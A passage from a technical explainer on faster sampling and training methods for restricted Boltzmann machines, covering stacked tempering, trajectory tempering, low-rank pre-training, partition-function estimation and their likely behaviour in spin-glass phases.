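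On the genome data, the researchers attached springs to the second and third principal components. Even with accurate averages, it was hard to bring the four clusters to their correct weights, but the researchers could tell from the measured potential when to lower the learning rate. The fit looked good after about 1,200 updates. A comparable machine trained with ordinary persistent chains relaxed about four times more slowly, even when both were sampled with tethering. On the 0s and 1s, the machine trained with tethering was also faster to sample afterwards with plain Gibbs sweeps, and its advantage grew with the number of updates. The group suspects that training with chains that are too short gives the machine's weights values that make relaxation slow.

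Slow sampling and the number of simulations required limit the method. The spring links all the visible units, so they are no longer independent when the hidden units are fixed. The sampler has to redraw them one at a time, which loses much of the speed of a graphics processor. The grid also grows quickly with the number of springs. At 250 targets per direction, two directions need 62,500 simulations and three need more than 15 million. As training activates more modes, one or two springs no longer separate all the valleys, and tethered chains start to get stuck as well. Attaching the springs to the hidden layer, which is usually smaller, might reduce the slowdown from redrawing units one at a time.

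### Stacked machines

Temperature is only one way to obtain an easier version of a machine. *Deep Tempering* (2014) uses further RBMs instead, each trained on the hidden configurations of the one below it. Its machines have hidden layers of similar size and learn at the same time. Stacked tempering, the version that Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues developed, trains them one after another and makes each hidden layer smaller than the last:

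1. Train the main RBM on the data.
2. For every data point, draw a hidden configuration. These configurations become the data for the next RBM, whose visible layer has the same size as the main machine's hidden layer.
3. Repeat until the top machine is small enough to sample easily.
4. To generate samples, run Gibbs sampling in all the machines. After each sweep, try to exchange the hidden configuration h of each machine with the visible configuration v′ of the machine above it.

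The rule accepts an exchange with probability

min(1, [P(h) Q(v′)] / [P(v′) Q(h)])

where Q is the lower machine's distribution over its hidden layer and P is the upper machine's distribution over its visible layer. Both partition functions cancel, so the rule needs only sums that a formula provides.

A single exchange can replace all the hidden units at once. The next half-sweep then draws a different digit, a coordinated change that changing one or two hidden units at a time could not achieve. The upper machines cross between classes easily because they keep fewer details. In a solvable case with two data points, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues found that with strong regularisation or few hidden units, both points end up with the same hidden representation. The chain can then reach either point on the way back down. In this setting, the speed-up over Gibbs sampling grows exponentially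 with the number of visible units.

The tests counted sweeps over all machines in the stack, so the extra machines had to earn back their cost:

- On the MNIST 0s and 1s, with hidden layers of 200, 100, 25 and 10 units, the stack changed digit frequently while Gibbs sampling stayed with the digit it started from.
- On artificial proteins that fold into one of two shapes, the stack crossed between the shapes, and more than 80 per cent of its sequences folded correctly. Gibbs sampling and parallel tempering almost never crossed.
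- On full MNIST, Gibbs sampling already changed between similar digits such as 3 and 8. The stack also moved directly between many dissimilar pairs.

Unlike tethering, stacking does not require anyone to identify the separating directions in advance, because the upper machines learn them.

### A round trip in one transition

In a stack, a configuration moves by at most one machine per exchange, so going to the top of a stack with three extra machines and back takes at least six exchanges. This is slow when training allows only a single sweep per update. Sekimoto and Yasuda (2026), in *Nonlocal Transition Kernel for Efficient Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, make the whole trip in one transition. Starting from the main machine, they draw the hidden units, try to exchange them with the machine above, and repeat this up to the top. There they run one Gibbs sweep, then attempt the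 same exchanges in reverse order on the way down, redrawing each machine's visible units as they pass.

An older method, tempered transitions, also makes a round trip through easier distributions, but it accepts or rejects the whole trip, so a rejection leaves the chain where it started. In the new kernel each exchange succeeds or fails separately, so the main machine always gets at least a local update. Sekimoto and Yasuda proved that the new kernel leaves every machine's distribution unchanged. For a stack of L extra machines, its round trip redraws as many units as one sweep of every machine. The steps have to run in sequence, whereas ordinary deep tempering can sweep all its machines in parallel.

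The first experiment examined a training failure in a machine small enough to analyse exactly. The machine had 10 visible and 100 hidden units and learned from 100 examples. With so few visible units, the likelihood could be calculated and the second-largest eigenvalue λ of the Gibbs transition matrix could be estimated. During training λ rose towards 1, so the relaxation time, 1/(1 − λ), grew. The errors in the estimated averages also grew, and the likelihood rose and then began to fall. Adding machines to the stack reduced the fall, and training with the new kernel looked stable with three extra machines. Ordinary deep tempering helped less.

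On five clustered datasets with 20 to 65 visible units, the new kernel gave likelihoods comparable to or better than those of Gibbs sampling and deep tempering. Its chains visited the clusters more often, and in the four cases small enough to measure, their distribution approached the machine's own in fewer transitions. These machines are far smaller than those used for genomes or digits, and the comparison is based on the number of transitions, not computing time. Sekimoto and Yasuda leave a theoretical analysis of the mixing time to future work.

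### Trajectory tempering

Parallel trajectory tempering, which Béreux and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses copies of the RBM saved at successive points of its training, so it needs neither a temperature ladder nor extra machines. The earliest copies have few active modes and are easy to sample, and the last is the target machine.

The algorithm alternates Gibbs sweeps in every saved model with attempts to exchange configurations between neighbours. Let E_t be the energy function of model t, let x_t be its current configuration, including both layers, and let

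D(x) = E_t(x) − E_{t−1}(x)

be the change in the energy of a configuration x between the two models. The rule accepts the exchange of x_t and x_{t−1} with probability

min(1, exp(D(x_t) − D(x_{t−1})))

If every energy in one model rises by the same constant, the constant cancels, so the rule does not need the partition functions.

The training path avoids the problem with a temperature ladder. When a mode passes its critical strength, the valleys separate gradually from a common starting point, as in the first transition that Bachtis and colleagues measured. Training also adjusts the biases at every step to keep each cluster's probability close to its share of the data. Neighbouring models therefore give each cluster similar probability, and a configuration from any cluster can pass between them.

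The tight and loose clusters show the size of the effect. At T = 1.05, the visible units of the heated machine take their preferred values 94.3 per cent of the time in the tight cluster and 78.9 per cent in the loose one. Now suppose that training passed through a model with exactly these percentages, but with a hidden bias that kept the clusters equally likely. The two machines differ only in that bias, by about 11.4. Take x_t from the tight cluster of the final model and x_{t−1} from the loose cluster of the neighbouring one. Typical values, leaving out the constant that cancels, are:

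| Neighbour of the final model | D(x_t) | D(x_{t−1}) | exp(D(x_t) − D(x_{t−1})) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated copy at T = 1.05 | 7.6 | 19.6 | 0.000006 |
| Earlier model with equal shares | −0.39 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

Averaged over the fluctuations of the configurations, the rule accepts about 56 per cent of exchanges with the earlier model.

Sampling requires one set of chains for each saved model. For a given change in the percentages, the exponent grows in proportion to the number of units, so a machine with four times as many units needs steps half as long and about twice as many models in the ladder. The models take little storage. For example, a genome machine with 805 visible and 100 hidden units has about 81,000 parameters.

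Béreux and colleagues found that the method outperformed earlier optimised samplers, and on the genome data it replaced runs of millions of Gibbs sweeps. Unlike stacking, it requires no additional training, but it does require models saved during training. If a bias runs away during training because persistent chains cannot redistribute between valleys, the training path contains a discontinuous transition. Exchanges between the models on either side of it would then fail, just as exchanges between temperatures do across such a transition.

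### Low-rank pre-training

Models saved during training help to sample the machine afterwards, but training still needs accurate gradients to get through the early transitions. Béreux and colleagues handle these transitions by computing the first stage of training without Markov chains. They restrict the weight matrix to a few singular modes along the leading principal components of the data.

With so few modes, the hidden units respond only to a handful of magnetisations, one per mode, so the probability of a visible configuration depends only on those magnetisations and the visible biases. One can tabulate the probability of each combination of magnetisations on a grid, which also gives the partition function. To sample, one picks a combination from the table and then draws visible units that match it. Successive samples are therefore independent, and barriers between clusters do not slow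 the sampling. Fitting the strengths of the modes is a convex problem, so it has no misleading local optima. Ordinary training with persistent chains then adds the remaining modes, starting with chains already distributed correctly over the main clusters.

The grid limits pre-training to a few directions, as it does tethering. Pre-training suits the genome data because a few principal components already separate the main groups. It did not help on full MNIST, which fits the finding that the first modes there do not split the distribution into isolated valleys. Pre-training also corrects only the beginning of training. If the balance between valleys has to change later, the persistent chains cannot change it, and the researcher needs one of the samplers above.

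### Estimating the likelihood

The models saved for trajectory tempering also give the partition function, and with it the likelihood. The ratio between the partition functions of two neighbouring models is an average over the earlier one:

Z_t / Z_{t−1} = mean of exp(−D(x)), with x drawn from model t − 1

One starts with a model whose partition function is known exactly, such as a machine with zero weights or the low-rank machine, and multiplies that partition function by the ratios along the path. The chains used for exchanges supply the samples, so the estimate takes little extra computation.

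For the machine with one hidden unit and 100 visible units, the partition function is exactly Z = 2(2 cosh w)^100. Estimating log Z in five steps of 0.1 from w = 0 to w = 0.5, with 1,000 independent samples per step, gives a standard error of about 0.09. Comparing two trained machines rarely requires more precision.

Annealed importance sampling multiplies similar ratios, but its chains pass through the intermediate distributions only once, usually as the temperature falls. Weights correct for this and make the estimate of Z unbiased, but in practice the correction may depend on events that never occur in the run.

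In the example of the tight and loose clusters, almost all chains that cool from a high temperature arrive in the loose cluster. The correct average includes extremely rare chains that reach the tight cluster and carry enormous weights, but a run with 1,000 chains will contain none of them. The estimate therefore misses the tight half of the distribution, making Z half as large as it should be and the log-likelihood 0.7 too high. If the missed cluster held 99 per cent of the probability, the log-likelihood would be 4.6 too high. The output does not reveal the error, because the chains all give similar results and the apparent uncertainty is small. Adding more intermediate temperatures does not fix this, for the same reason that it does not fix parallel tempering.

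In 2022 Béreux and colleagues expected such estimates to be badly wrong on clustered data. Two years later, on problems where they could check the answer, they found that estimates made along the training path were more accurate than annealed importance sampling and took less computation.

Following Z during training is an older idea. *On Tracking The Partition Function*, by Desjardins, Courville and Bengio, combined the change in Z at each gradient update with the differences in Z across a small set of temperatures. Both approaches depend on chains that represent each model properly. If persistent chains supply the samples after the share of chains in each valley has frozen, every ratio uses the wrong mixture, and the errors add up along the path. Exchanges between the saved models prevent this as long as configurations keep travelling along the whole ladder.

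### Which methods would work in a spin glass

All of these methods were designed for valleys that the data put there, and most of the evidence comes from such cases.

Tethering would fail in a spin glass because it needs a few known directions that separate the valleys, and in that phase the magnetisation along every learned pattern is zero. Low-rank pre-training is also limited to a few directions. It would still prepare the learned modes correctly, but it cannot represent disorder spread over hundreds of modes.

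Parallel tempering has the best record. The spin-glass transition of a random machine is continuous, with the overlap growing from zero as the weights pass the threshold, so a temperature ladder avoids the sudden change that makes it fail on clustered data. Hartnett and colleagues used parallel tempering to get within 1.9 per cent of the known lowest energy of random machines. Below the transition, however, the valleys that dominate at one temperature may be quite different from those that dominate at a slightly lower one, which slows the movement of configurations along the ladder.

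For a random machine without biases, trajectory tempering would be the same as parallel tempering, because strengthening all the weights by a common factor is equivalent to cooling. The results for small random machines therefore carry over to it. They are less informative about a trained machine that becomes glassy late in training, when many modes have grown and started to interfere. Exchanges along the training trajectory would work if the disordered valleys formed gradually, but nobody has measured whether they do. Béreux and colleagues did not test the method on a machine in a spin-glass phase.

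Stacking depends on the upper machines learning a simpler description of the hidden configurations. Clustered data have one, since a few units can record which cluster a configuration belongs to. The frozen arrangements of a spin glass have no obvious short description. The mirror-image magnet used to test stacked tempering was not frustrated, so it did not test this case.

The failure that Sekimoto and Yasuda analysed in a small machine is closer to the disordered case. Their 100 examples came from a machine with weak random weights (σ = 0.14), so the data had almost no structure. A machine with 100 hidden units can memorise such examples one by one, which gives it many unrelated valleys, and the round trips through the stack did help there. But 10 visible units have only 1,024 configurations, so the result is little evidence about machines in which the number of valleys grows exponentially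 with size.
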